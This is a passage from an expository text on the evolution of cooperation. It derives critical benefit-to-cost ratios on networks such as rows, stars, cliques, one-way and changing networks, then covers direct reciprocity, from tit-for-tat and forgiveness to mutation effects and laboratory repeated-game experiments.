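where p<sub>ik</sub> is the chance that a walk at i moves next to k. The 1 counts the present step, and the rest is the average time still to go. There is one such equation for each pair of individuals, all of them linear, so a computer can solve them together. Allen and colleagues prove that τ<sub>ij</sub> is also the expected time for which i and j have different strategies before one strategy takes over.

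Take four individuals in a row, A–B–C–D. If A's walk moves, it can only go to B, and the two walks meet. If B's walk moves, it goes to A or to C with equal chance. So τ<sub>AB</sub> = 1 + τ<sub>AC</sub>/4. The other pairs give similar equations, and the solution is this:

| pair | A and B, or C and D | B and C | A and C, or B and D | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coalescence time | 15/7 = 2.14 | 23/7 = 3.29 | 32/7 = 4.57 | 39/7 = 5.57 |

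### The threshold

Under death-birth updating, a cooperator competes for empty places with individuals two steps away, who are helped by individuals one step further on. Let t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub> and t<sub>3</sub> be the average coalescence times between the two ends of a random walk of one, two and three steps. Each walk starts at an individual with probability proportional to its number of neighbours, since an individual with twice as many neighbours is twice as likely to become the ancestor of everyone.

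Let T be the expected time until one strategy takes over. The cooperator pays c for all of that time. Its neighbour cooperates alongside it for T − t<sub>1</sub> on average, the rival two steps away for T − t<sub>2</sub>, and the rival's neighbour for T − t<sub>3</sub>. Selection favours cooperation if the cooperator earns more than the rival:

b(T − t<sub>1</sub>) − cT > b(T − t<sub>3</sub>) − c(T − t<sub>2</sub>).

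T cancels, which leaves b(t<sub>3</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>) > ct<sub>2</sub>. If t<sub>3</sub> is greater than t<sub>1</sub>, the critical ratio is

(b/c)\* = t<sub>2</sub> / (t<sub>3</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>).

When the condition holds, ρ<sub>C</sub> is above 1/N and ρ<sub>D</sub> is below it. This requires a cooperator to get more help from its neighbours than its rivals get from theirs, by enough to cover its extra cost.

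For the row of four, t<sub>1</sub> = 53/21, t<sub>2</sub> = 32/21 and t<sub>3</sub> = 61/21, so the critical ratio t<sub>2</sub>/(t<sub>3</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>) is (32/21)/(8/21) = 4. On a regular network of N individuals with k neighbors each, t<sub>2</sub> is N − 2 and t<sub>3</sub> − t<sub>1</sub> is N/k − 2, so the critical ratio is (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), the same as the finite-population formula for regular networks.

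### Stars

A star has one hub and n leaves, each of which has only the hub as a neighbour. A random walk on it alternates between the hub and a leaf, so a walk of one or three steps has the hub at one end and a leaf at the other. All hub-leaf pairs have the same coalescence time, so t<sub>3</sub> = t<sub>1</sub>, and no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough for selection to favour cooperation.

When a leaf dies, only the hub can replace it, so there is no competition. When the hub dies, the leaves compete to replace it, but all of them have received the same benefit from the hub. They differ only in whether they bore the cost of cooperating, so cooperators are at a disadvantage.

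Joining two stars by a link between their hubs changes this. When one hub dies, the other hub now competes with the dead hub's leaves. A cooperating hub has mostly cooperating leaves, because they copy it, and so earns about b − c. The leaves of a defecting hub earn at most 0. In the opposite case, a defecting hub with defecting leaves earns about 0 and competes with cooperating leaves that earn b − c. So the contest between stars favours cooperators if b is greater than c, while the cost still counts against them inside each star. The critical ratio depends on the number of leaves:

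| leaves on each of two stars | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| critical b/c | 4 | 3.32 | 2.67 | 2.52 | 5/2 |

With one leaf each, the two stars are the row of four.

When m stars, each with very many leaves, are joined by linking every pair of hubs, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is (3m − 1)/(2m − 2). This is 5/2 for two stars, 2 for three and 1.61 for ten, and it approaches 3/2 as m grows. Individuals in these networks have about two neighbours on average, so with more than three stars cooperation can succeed at a ratio below the average degree, which never happens on regular networks.

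Where two stars are linked matters less than whether they are linked. Linking the hub of one large star to a leaf of the other gives a critical ratio of 3, and linking two leaves gives 2.8. Linking the leaves of a single star in pairs makes what Allen and colleagues call a ceiling fan. Its critical ratio is 8 with many leaves but still negative with only four.

### Spite

If t<sub>3</sub> is smaller than t<sub>1</sub>, the formula gives a negative threshold. Helping then benefits the cooperator's rivals more than the cooperator, and a larger b increases the cooperator's disadvantage. A negative b represents spite, in which an individual gives up c to reduce another's payoff. Selection favours spite if b/c is below the negative threshold.

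In a well-mixed population of N individuals, the threshold is −(N − 1). In a population of four, selection therefore favours giving up 1 unit of payoff to reduce another individual's by more than 3. This lowers the average payoff of the other three by more than 1, so the spiteful individual gains relative to them despite its own loss. In a population of 1,000, the harm would have to exceed 999, so this kind of spite is plausible only in small populations or in small, crowded parts of large ones.

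Allen and colleagues calculated the threshold for every connected network of up to seven individuals:

| individuals | networks | positive threshold | negative (spite) | infinite (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| 6 | 112 | 43 | 65 | 4 |
| 7 | 853 | 400 | 450 | 3 |

In networks of four individuals, selection can favour cooperation only when they are arranged in a row. When the threshold benefit-to-cost ratio is positive, it is always above 1, so selection under this rule never favours help whose cost exceeds its benefit.

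### A survey of random networks

Allen and colleagues generated 1.3 million larger random networks, each with 100 to 150 individuals, using ten standard methods. Of these, 71% had a positive threshold, so cooperation could succeed on them if b/c was high enough. Every positive threshold was above the network's average degree. Thresholds rose as networks became denser, until no b/c ratio was high enough for cooperation to succeed.

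The 71% depends on the recipes and the range of densities that the team chose, so it doesn't estimate how common cooperative networks are in nature. The spread of thresholds is more informative. Networks with the same average degree had very different thresholds, and even two networks of six individuals with the same degrees (3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1) can differ. Other researchers had proposed approximating the threshold by the average degree of a random individual's neighbours, which was reasonable for many of the networks but missed much of this variation.

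How often a choice of partner is returned is a better guide to the critical benefit-to-cost ratio. Suppose an individual picks a neighbour at random, and that neighbour then picks one of its own neighbours at random. Let p̄ be the probability that the neighbour picks the first individual back, averaged over the network with suitable weights. On many large networks, the critical ratio is close to 1/p̄. If every individual has k neighbours, p̄ is 1/k, which gives the k rule.

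Strong ties raise p̄. Suppose 100 individuals all interact with one another, but each interacts with one partner w times as often as with anyone else. Cooperation can succeed only if w is above 12. The critical ratio is 62 for w = 20, 4.1 for w = 100 and 1.2 for w = 1,000. A population in which everyone interacts can therefore support cooperation if each individual spends most of its time with one partner.

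The same effect appears in records of animal associations. Counting every observed association among certain Grevy's zebras, or among Asiatic wild asses, gives a network so dense that it behaves like a well-mixed population. Giving most weight to associations that occur more often than expected by chance makes the benefit-to-cost threshold for cooperation positive and attainable. These calculations are based only on which animals were seen together, and do not show that zebras help their preferred companions.

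### Joining groups that cannot cooperate alone

In a clique, everyone is linked to everyone else, and selection favours spite. *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* (Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues, 2018) shows that a few links between cliques can make the threshold positive. Its approximations hold for large cliques, so the last column, which applies them to cliques of n = 20 individuals, is only a rough guide.

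| arrangement | critical b/c, large n | for n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| one clique | negative | none |
| two cliques, one direct link | n² | 400 |
| two cliques, one go-between | 2n²/5 | 160 |
| two cliques, a chain of two go-betweens | 4n | 80 |
| five cliques around one go-between | 5n/3 | 33 |
| five cliques in a ring | 5n/3 | 33 |

The cause is the competition between communities that Pires and Broom describe. Their threshold for two communities under death-birth updating, (n − 1)², is the same one Allen and colleagues had found for two equal groups with very weak ties between all their members.

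Fotouhi and colleagues conclude that growing worldwide connection could promote cooperation if people manage it properly. The results for cliques are less hopeful. Even in the better arrangements of cliques of 20, an act must bring a benefit 33 times its cost, and this threshold grows with the size of the clique. The links between cliques must also stay few. If everyone in one clique were linked to everyone in the other, the two would form a larger clique, in which cooperation again has no chance.

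Stars benefit much more, because for large stars the critical ratio no longer depends on size. For m large stars, it is (3m − 1)/(2m − 2) whether the hubs form a ring or are all linked to one another. Two large stars of equal size have a critical ratio of 2.5, but this rises to 4.5 if one has ten times as many leaves as the other.

### Who pays, and for whom

All the thresholds so far for irregular networks use averaged payoffs. Allen and colleagues also give a formula for summed payoffs, in which a cooperator pays c for each neighbour and each neighbour receives b. Summing payoffs lowers the critical ratio for two joined stars of 100 leaves each from 2.52 to about 1.07. A hub can now earn up to 100(b − c) from its leaves, which is far more than a single leaf's costs and is positive whenever b exceeds c.

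McAvoy, Allen and Nowak, in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, separate the ways in which costs and benefits can depend on the number of neighbours. A cooperator may pay for each neighbour, as when it grooms them one by one. It may pay once for a good that the neighbours divide, such as a fixed amount of donated blood. Or it may pay once for something that all of them can use in full, such as a clean park or a piece of free software. On a regular network the three differ only in the scale of b and c. On a star with three leaves, where everyone cooperates and b = 2 and c = 1, they lead to different payoffs:

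| cooperator's cost and benefit | hub's payoff | each leaf's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| c for each neighbour, and b to each | 3 | 1 |
| c once, and b divided among neighbours | 5 | −0.33 |
| c once, and b to each neighbour | 5 | 1 |

When the neighbours divide the benefit, the leaves are worse off than if nobody cooperated, although b is twice c and the group gains 4. Cooperation can therefore spread and leave most of the population poorer. If cooperators pay a cost for each neighbour, this cannot happen under any of the imitation rules the team studied.

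Under pairwise comparison, cooperation never succeeds on a regular network, but it can on some irregular ones. One of these is the rich club, in which rich individuals are linked to each other and to every poor individual, while the poor are not linked to one another. With six rich individuals and very many poor ones, the critical ratio is 23 if cooperators incur the cost c for each neighbour. If they incur it only once, the critical ratio approaches zero, and cooperation can spread even when b is smaller than c. In that case, a rich individual's benefits grow with the number of poor cooperators while its own cost stays at c, so the cost hardly affects whom others copy.

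The way cooperators bear the cost changes the size of the threshold but never its sign, which depends only on how they distribute the benefit. Under death-birth updating in a large rich club, for example, the threshold is positive if cooperators divide a fixed benefit among their neighbours. It is negative if each neighbour receives b, whether cooperators bear the cost once or many times.

In *Personalised strategy of allocating social goods in structured populations*, Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2025) let each cooperator help only some of its neighbours, at a cost of c for each one helped. On a network of 20 individuals with an average of six neighbours, they drew the recipients at random 10,000 times. The critical ratio tended to be lowest when each cooperator helped just one neighbour and was highest when it helped them all, because a hub that helps every neighbour bears such a high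 total cost that others are unlikely to copy it.

They then searched for the best recipient for each individual. In the best arrangements, individuals with few neighbours help hubs, and hubs help individuals with few neighbours. A cooperating hub with many helpers earns a lot, so its neighbours copy it. But if that hub helped a defecting hub, it would strengthen its most dangerous rival.

A simple rule comes close to the best result. Let ξ be the average squared degree divided by the square of the average degree, which measures how unequal the degrees are. Individuals with fewer than N/(4ξ) neighbours should help their best-connected neighbour, and the rest should help their least-connected one. On networks where degrees vary little, nobody has that many neighbours, so everyone should help their best-connected neighbour. The rule needs only the neighbours' degrees and one number for the whole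 network. However, the model assumes that individuals follow the rule from the start and does not explain how such preferences would evolve.

### One-way ties

Help often flows in only one direction. In almost two-thirds of the visiting ties between families in San Juan Sur, a village in Costa Rica, one family visited another that never returned the visit. One-way ties do not necessarily rule out cooperation, even though clusters of cooperators depend on neighbours helping one another.

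In *Evolution of cooperation with asymmetric social interactions*, Su and Plotkin (2021) consider networks in which each individual can help k/2 neighbours and can receive help from k/2 others. If individuals copy those who can help them, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio on a large random network is k − 1. When a cooperator is compared with a defector, it has on average k/(2(k − 1)) more cooperators among those who can help it. It loses ck/2 by helping, so it has the higher payoff if b/c > k − 1. If individuals instead copy those whom they can help, the critical ratio is k(k − 1)/(k − 2). For k = 10, the two values are 9 and 11.25.

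When a proportion p of the ties are one-way and k is large, the threshold is k(2 − p)²/(4 − 3p) for both directions of copying. It equals k when none or all of the ties are one-way, and it is lowest at p = 2/3, about the proportion in San Juan Sur. One-way ties make it more likely that a cooperator's helpers are also cooperators, but two-way ties are twice as valuable in this respect, so a mixture is best.

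The gain on regular networks is small, since the critical ratio can fall only to 8k/9, which is 8.9 instead of 10 for k = 10. Su and Plotkin report that on irregular networks, changing directions in the right places can alter the critical ratio by orders of magnitude.

### Networks that change

Clusters also need time to form, so one would expect cooperation to suffer if links keep changing. In *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks*, Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023) consider changes that do not depend on anyone's behaviour, such as seasonal ones. Half of the population forms a star and the other half a clique, joined by a single link. From time to time the two halves swap structures. Payoffs are summed over neighbours.

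If the network never changes, the threshold is negative for populations of 17 or more, and about −N/2 for large populations of size N. If each individual updates its strategy about once, on average, between network changes, the threshold is positive for any population size and approaches 7 in large ones. So switching between two networks can favour cooperation even though each network alone would favour spite.

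Cooperators spread quickly in the star and decline slowly in the clique. On a fixed network they take over the star but spread no further, and eventually a defector reaches the hub and defectors take over the star. If the halves swap structures before then, the group in which cooperators were declining becomes a star, where they can recover. The other group, in which cooperators are already numerous, becomes a clique, and they decline there more slowly than they grow in the new star. The advantage of swapping disappears once the average interval between swaps exceeds about 2.4N updates per individual, or 97 in a population of 40, and the threshold is negative again.

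With four stars and four cliques, and 1,200 individuals in total, swapping also lowers the threshold, from 188.1 to 3.49. But swaps between random networks without separate communities make cooperation harder, as expected if these swaps only break up clusters.

Su and colleagues also split the links of one network into two networks and let the population alternate between them. The critical ratio was about twice as high when one network had nearly all the links as when each had half. Variation in the timing of changes, with bursts of rapid change and quieter periods, tends instead to favour cooperation.

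### Social comparison and risk

Two models from 2026 keep the network fixed and change how people judge success. In *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), an individual's fitness is based on its own payoff plus λ times its neighbours' average payoff. If λ is positive, an individual whose neighbours do well looks more worth copying. The team calls this assimilative comparison, and calls the reverse, when λ is negative, contrastive comparison.

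Using this fitness in Allen and colleagues' comparison of rivals changes the critical ratio on a large regular network without triangles from k to (k + λ)/(1 + λ). For k = 4, the ratio falls to 3 if λ = 0.5 and rises to 7 if λ = −0.5. At λ = −1, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. The ratio changes because part of the benefit a cooperator gives its neighbours now raises its own fitness, or lowers it if λ is negative.

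Xiong and colleagues find effects in the same directions on irregular networks. If only one individual compares itself with others, its influence on the threshold grows roughly in proportion to its number of neighbours. When they used a computer search to choose a separate λ for each individual to make cooperation as easy as possible, the values varied widely but were mostly positive.

In *Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference*, Yu, Sheng and Wang (2026) add punishment after the donation game. Cooperators punish defectors with probability p, and defectors with more cooperating neighbours lose more when punished. Someone deciding whether to copy a defector weighs the defector's payoffs with and without punishment. A risk-averse person gives more weight to the punished payoff, and a risk-seeking person to the unpunished one. The parameter A measures this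 attitude, from −1 (risk-averse) to 1 (risk-seeking).

On a large star, the critical ratio becomes 3(1 + Qp)/[Bp(1 − A)] if p is at most 0.5. B is the severity of the punishment, Q sets its cost to cooperators, and A is the hub's attitude to risk. The leaves' attitudes do not matter because a leaf can copy only the hub. With B = 0.2, Q = 0 and p = 0.5, the critical ratio is 30 for a risk-neutral hub and 15 for a fully risk-averse one. Without punishment, the ratio would be infinite.

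Most of this improvement comes from the punishment rather than the attitude to risk. With punishment, the threshold is finite even if the hub is risk-neutral, and full risk aversion halves it. At Q = 0, punishment does not reduce the cooperators' payoffs. At Q = 1, the threshold would be 45 for a risk-neutral hub and 22.5 for a fully risk-averse one. In a large well-mixed population, the same model gives a critical ratio of at least 6/B, which depends on the population's average attitude to risk.

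### The limits of these results

Every threshold in this section assumes weak selection. Allen and colleagues found that their formula remained highly accurate in simulations of networks with 100 individuals in which cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%, the cost that others had measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast.

Thresholds that compare chances of takeover are of little use when stronger selection lets cooperators and defectors coexist, as it can on a lattice. Wang and colleagues simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma on a 100 × 100 lattice. With β = 0.01, one strategy soon took over, but with β = 0.1, cooperators and defectors coexisted in shifting clusters. The share of cooperators over time is a more useful measure for such a population. The assumption of weak selection also becomes stricter on networks with hubs if payoffs are summed. A hub with 100 neighbours can earn 100 times as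 much as a leaf, so β must be small enough for even that payoff to have little effect on fitness.

The thresholds are also hard to compute. A population of 100 has 4,950 pairs, each with its own coalescence time, and a population of 1,000 has 499,500. Solving the general equations of McAvoy, Allen and Nowak in the standard way takes time proportional to N⁶ for a population of size N, so doubling the population multiplies the work by 64. Wang and colleagues estimate that a personal laptop has enough memory for about 1,000 individuals, and the largest population they found in the literature had about 5,000. The same laptop can simulate a lattice of 160,000 individuals.

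Without weak selection, the exact chance of takeover depends on which individuals cooperate, so it can't be calculated from pairs alone. A population of 100 has about 10³⁰ possible arrangements of cooperators and defectors. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of mutants that modify population structure*, solving the resulting equations is practical only for very small populations or special networks. A well-mixed population of 100 is easy because only the number of cooperators matters, which leaves 101 cases. Stars are manageable for a similar reason.

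*The computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics* (Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2016) shows that no fast method is likely to work for every network. In its model, individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and those with a negative payoff do not reproduce. Even deciding whether a mutant has any chance of taking over is NP-hard. A fast general method would therefore also solve a large class of famously difficult problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Approximating the chance is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to such a problem.

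In one of their proofs, they build a network in which the mutants' possible routes correspond to ways of pairing the members of two sets. Anyone who could calculate the chance of takeover could therefore also count the pairings, which is a hard problem. If fitness is an exponential function of payoff, a mutant on a connected network always has some chance of taking over, so the question of whether it can becomes easy, but approximating the chance remains as hard as before. These worst-case results rule out a simple formula for all games on all networks, but not for particular networks. Weak selection avoids the problem because the game's first-order effect depends only on pairs of individuals.

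## Repeated encounters and reputation

In the models so far, cooperators help others regardless of how those others have behaved. Individuals who meet repeatedly can instead base their help on past behavior, so that defecting now means losing help later. Biologists call this direct reciprocity. Robert Trivers proposed it in 1971 as an explanation for help between non-relatives.

The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. According to the review *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, tit-for-tat won Robert Axelrod's computer tournament of strategies submitted by experts, and some later studies found similar behaviour in animals and people.

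### How often players must meet

Suppose that two players play the donation game and that each round leads to another with probability w, the continuation probability. The second round takes place with probability w and the third with probability w², so on average they play 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w) rounds. Nowak compares tit-for-tat with a permanent defector:

| | against tit-for-tat | against a permanent defector |
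|---|---|---|
| tit-for-tat earns | (b − c)/(1 − w) | −c |
| a permanent defector earns | b | 0 |

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round. A defector who meets tit-for-tat receives b once and nothing afterwards. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a rare defector therefore does worse if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to

w > c/b, or b/c > 1/w.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the probability of another round, w, must exceed 1/3 for tit-for-tat to resist defectors, which means more than 1.5 rounds on average. At w = 0.5, two tit-for-tat players earn an average of 4 each over the whole encounter, while a defector playing against tit-for-tat earns 3. At w = 0.2, the tit-for-tat players earn 2.5 each and the defector still earns 3.

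A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns (b − wc)/(1 − w²) against tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat players each earn more than this if w > c/b, so the threshold is the same.

### Stability is easier than invasion

Tit-for-tat can resist defectors more easily than it can replace them. Among permanent defectors a single tit-for-tat player loses c in the first round and gains nothing, so defection is stable at every w and every b/c. The outcome depends on how many tit-for-tat players there are. If their share is x, they earn more than defectors when

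x > c(1 − w) / [w(b − c)].

This break-even share also determines the thresholds for the two stricter criteria of success. In a large population under weak selection, tit-for-tat is more likely to replace defectors than the reverse if the break-even share is below one half, which requires b/c > (2 − w)/w. By the one-third rule, a single tit-for-tat player's fixation probability exceeds 1/N if the share is below one third, which requires b/c > (3 − 2w)/w.

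| w | average rounds | b/c for stability | b/c to be the likelier to take over | b/c for a fixation probability above 1/N | break-even share if b/c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 3 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.33 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.5% |

The three thresholds exceed 1 by (1 − w)/w, 2(1 − w)/w and 3(1 − w)/w, so the gaps between them are large when encounters are short and shrink toward zero as encounters get longer. With b = 3 and c = 1, w must exceed 1/3, 1/2 and 3/5 respectively to meet them.

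Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, describe the same limitation by splitting the dilemma into two parts, the temptation to exploit a cooperator and the fear of cooperating with a defector. Reciprocity reduces only the temptation, whereas kin selection, group selection and networks reduce both, so cooperators can spread in those models even when they are rare.

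A little assortment is enough to get reciprocity started. With r defined as in the derivation of Hamilton's rule, a few tit-for-tat players among defectors spread when r > c(1 − w)/(b − wc). For b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, r must exceed 0.048, compared with 0.33 for unconditional help under Hamilton's rule. *Evolution of Cooperation* notes that r need not come from kinship, since anything that makes tit-for-tat players more likely to meet each other can produce it.

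### Mistakes

Tit-for-tat works badly when players sometimes defect by accident. Suppose Ann and Bob have been cooperating and Ann defects by mistake. The table shows their moves, Ann's first, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

| round | two tit-for-tat players | two win-stay, lose-shift players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ann's mistake) | D, C | D, C |
| 2 | C, D | D, D |
| 3 | D, C | C, C |
| 4 | C, D | C, C |

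After one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads both to defect. In a long game with rare mistakes, they spend a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each therefore cooperates only half the time, however rare mistakes are. With b = 3 and c = 1, each player's average payoff per round falls from 2 to 1.

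Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after cooperation, and after a defection it forgives with probability f. One mistake then leads to (1 − f)/f further defections on average, which is 2 if f = 1/3. But too much forgiveness invites exploitation. In a very long game, defecting once saves c and loses the partner's next act of help with probability 1 − f, so it doesn't pay if (1 − f)b > c. Forgiveness is therefore safe up to

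f = 1 − c/b,

or 2/3 for b = 3 and c = 1. A permanent defector would earn fb per round, which at this limit equals the b − c that cooperators earn.

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if the other player cooperated and switches if the other defected. As the table shows, two such players restore cooperation after one round of mutual defection. Against a permanent defector, the strategy switches every round and so cooperates half the time. The defector earns b/2 per round on average, while two players using win-stay, lose-shift each earn b − c, so the strategy is stable only if b > 2c.

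Win-stay, lose-shift exploits unconditional cooperators. After defecting against one by accident, it keeps defecting because the payoff is high. Unconditional cooperators earn less than it does and cannot spread. Generous tit-for-tat lacks this protection because it earns the same as unconditional cooperation when everyone cooperates.

### Which strategies evolve

Cooperation and defection can both be stable in the same game, so researchers use simulations to find out which one evolves. Most simulations have assumed that mutations are so rare that each mutant takes over or dies out before the next one appears. In these simulations, populations of players who remembered one round cooperated at a high level only if b/c was above about 2. For example, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) found high cooperation only when b/c was high, in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*.

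Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, showed that frequent mutation changes this result. In their main simulations, a strategy consists of the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. In each generation an individual adopts a random strategy with probability u and otherwise updates by pairwise comparison with selection strength β = 10.

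With 100 or 200 individuals and a mutation rate of 1%, there was substantial cooperation even when the cost-to-benefit ratio (c/b) was above 1/2. The best mutation rate for 100 individuals was between 1% and 3%, or between 3% and 5% if players also remembered their own last move. At rates somewhat above 10%, cooperation almost disappeared.

To find the cause, Tkadlec and colleagues limited players to three strategies: permanent defection, unconditional cooperation and generous tit-for-tat with f = 0.1. With b = 1, c = 0.7, N = 100 and β = 10, most players used generous tit-for-tat at mutation rates from 2.5% to 6.3%, and about 90% of moves were cooperative. At rates of 0.4% or less, virtually everyone defected.

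When mutations are rare, cooperation ends through drift. In a population of generous tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators earn the same as everyone else and can become common by chance. Defectors can then exploit them and take over. To check this explanation, Tkadlec and colleagues replaced unconditional cooperation with a second copy of permanent defection. Cooperation was then high at every sufficiently low mutation rate.

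Frequent mutation helps in two ways. It keeps adding generous tit-for-tat players to a population of defectors, so they are more likely to reach the break-even share of 26% for these payoffs. It also keeps a few defectors in a cooperative population. Unconditional cooperators always help these defectors, whereas generous tit-for-tat helps them only one time in ten. If 2% of the population defects, generous tit-for-tat earns 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.013 more per round than unconditional cooperation, which works against the drift.

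### Cooperation when the benefit barely exceeds the cost

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) extended the simulations to much larger populations. Tkadlec and colleagues had everyone play everyone else, which is slow to simulate. In the new model, each individual chooses one partner per generation, which makes a population of 100,000 feasible. A strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round. Mutant strategies are random, but each probability has a one-third chance of being almost 0 and a one-third chance of being almost 1.

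For extreme costs, Nowak ran the three combinations below, 30 times each, in very long games.

| population N | mutation rate | selection strength β | c/b = 0.95 and 0.99 | c/b = 0.998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 100 | near-complete cooperation | almost none |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | near-complete cooperation | almost none |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 100 | near-complete cooperation | a small, variable remainder |

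Cooperation was still high at c/b = 0.997 but collapsed between 0.997 and 0.998, which puts the limit at a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 1.003. The two larger populations cooperated more as costs rose, and the one with β = 100 did best.

Cooperation also depends on population size and the strength of selection. When Nowak varied only the population size at a cost-to-benefit ratio (c/b) of 0.99, cooperation failed completely below about 2,500 individuals and reached 91% at 100,000. Selection that is too strong can also suppress cooperation. At c/b = 0.95 and a selection strength (β) of 10,000, a population of 100 cooperated at most 15% of the time.

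Drift towards unconditional cooperation is again the main threat, and its effect depended on population size in Nowak's measurements at c/b = 0.95 and β = 10. With 100 individuals, more frequent mutation only shortened the periods of cooperation. With 1,000, a mutation rate of about 0.03% lengthened them to about 50,000 generations, 2.5 times as long as under very rare mutation. Nowak's explanation is that large populations can hold a diverse set of strategies, which slows the drift. More frequent mutation shortened periods of defection in populations of every size, from between 80,000 and 270,000 generations when mutations were rare to a few hundred at a mutation rate of 0.5%.

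A limit must exist because each player gains b − c from mutual cooperation but can gain an extra c by defecting against a cooperator. At b = 1 and c = 0.997, two cooperators earn 0.003 each per round, and either could earn 0.997 more by defecting. Stronger selection magnifies both differences equally. These games were infinitely long, and the results were essentially unchanged when each round had a 0.1% chance of being the last. The rule w > c/b still applies, where w is the probability of another round, so at c/b = 0.997 players need to expect more than 333 rounds together.

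### How much depends on the mutations

These results depend on which new strategies mutation produces. In Nowak's scheme, one mutant in 81 plays tit-for-tat, apart from rare mistakes. A population of 1,000 with a 1% mutation rate has ten mutants per generation, so a new tit-for-tat player appears about every eight generations. When mutation did not favour probabilities near 0 and 1, the process resolved few of the games Nowak studied.

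Reciprocity may evolve much less easily in nature. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, reciprocal helping never arose spontaneously among simulated robots, and the vast majority became plain defectors. Adding one reciprocator per generation on average raised helping to fairly high levels in all 15 runs, so the obstacle was a lack of reciprocators rather than selection against them.

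García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found that reasonable alternatives to uniform mutation produced less cooperation. *When and how does mutation-generated variation promote the evolution of cooperation?* argues that mutation usually benefits permanent defectors most, because random strategies often help them, though intermediate mutation rates can benefit cooperation. In a simulation with 100 individuals and β = 2, *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reports that cooperation fell slightly, from 82.5% without mutation to 75.6% at a mutation rate of 30%. Cooperation was already high without mutation, so mutation had little room to increase it.

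Nowak's result is therefore best read as showing that a benefit-to-cost ratio close to 1 does not in itself prevent cooperation from evolving. Whether cooperation evolves at such ratios in real populations depends on their size, how long partners stay together and how easily reciprocal strategies arise. People seem to fit the assumptions about mutation rate, at least. Tkadlec and colleagues point out that people in experiments try out strategies at random far more often than rare-mutation models allow.

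### Repeated games in the laboratory

Economists test these thresholds by having a computer decide at random, after each round, whether a pair plays another. When a pairing ends, players start again with someone new, so they can learn how the game works. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined continuation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75 with three payoffs for mutual cooperation. Players always earned 25 points each for mutual defection, and a defector facing a cooperator earned 50 while the cooperator earned 12.

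For payoffs like these, the condition for stability is w > (50 − R)/25, where R is the reward for mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat is the better choice against a partner equally likely to use tit-for-tat or permanent defection if w > (63 − R)/38.

| reward R | w needed for stability | w needed against an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

With experience, cooperation became common at w = 0.75 when the reward was 40 or 48. It stayed low at w = 0.75 with a reward of 32 and at w = 0.5 with a reward of 40, where tit-for-tat was stable but did worse than always defecting against an even mixture of the two. At w = 0.5 with a reward of 48, tit-for-tat was stable and did better against that mixture, yet cooperation settled at an intermediate level.

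Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) later pooled the data from many such experiments in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. People cooperated more when cooperation could be stable, but that alone did not lead most of them to cooperate. Cooperation was high only when it was a good choice even for a player who doubted that the partner would reciprocate. In the donation game, this means the break-even share is low. At b/c = 3, cooperation is worthwhile for a player who thinks the partner is at least 50% likely to reciprocate if w = 0.5, but only 5.6% likely if w = 0.9.

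So w > c/b is necessary for cooperation in the laboratory, but it predicts the level of cooperation poorly, and the stricter thresholds predict it better. Most participants' choices were consistent with permanent defection, tit-for-tat or the grim strategy, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects from then on.

### Reciprocity between relatives

Relatives often meet repeatedly, so kinship and reciprocity can act together. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Kinship can hinder cooperation in heterogeneous populations*, add r times a relative's payoff to a player's own. This method can mislead, but they checked that it agrees here with the traditional calculation of inclusive fitness. For two equal players using the grim strategy, cooperation is stable if

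w > (c − rb)/(b − rc).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold falls from 0.33 for unrelated players to 0.22 for cousins and 0.09 for half-siblings. Full siblings should cooperate even if they meet only once, because rb is greater than c.

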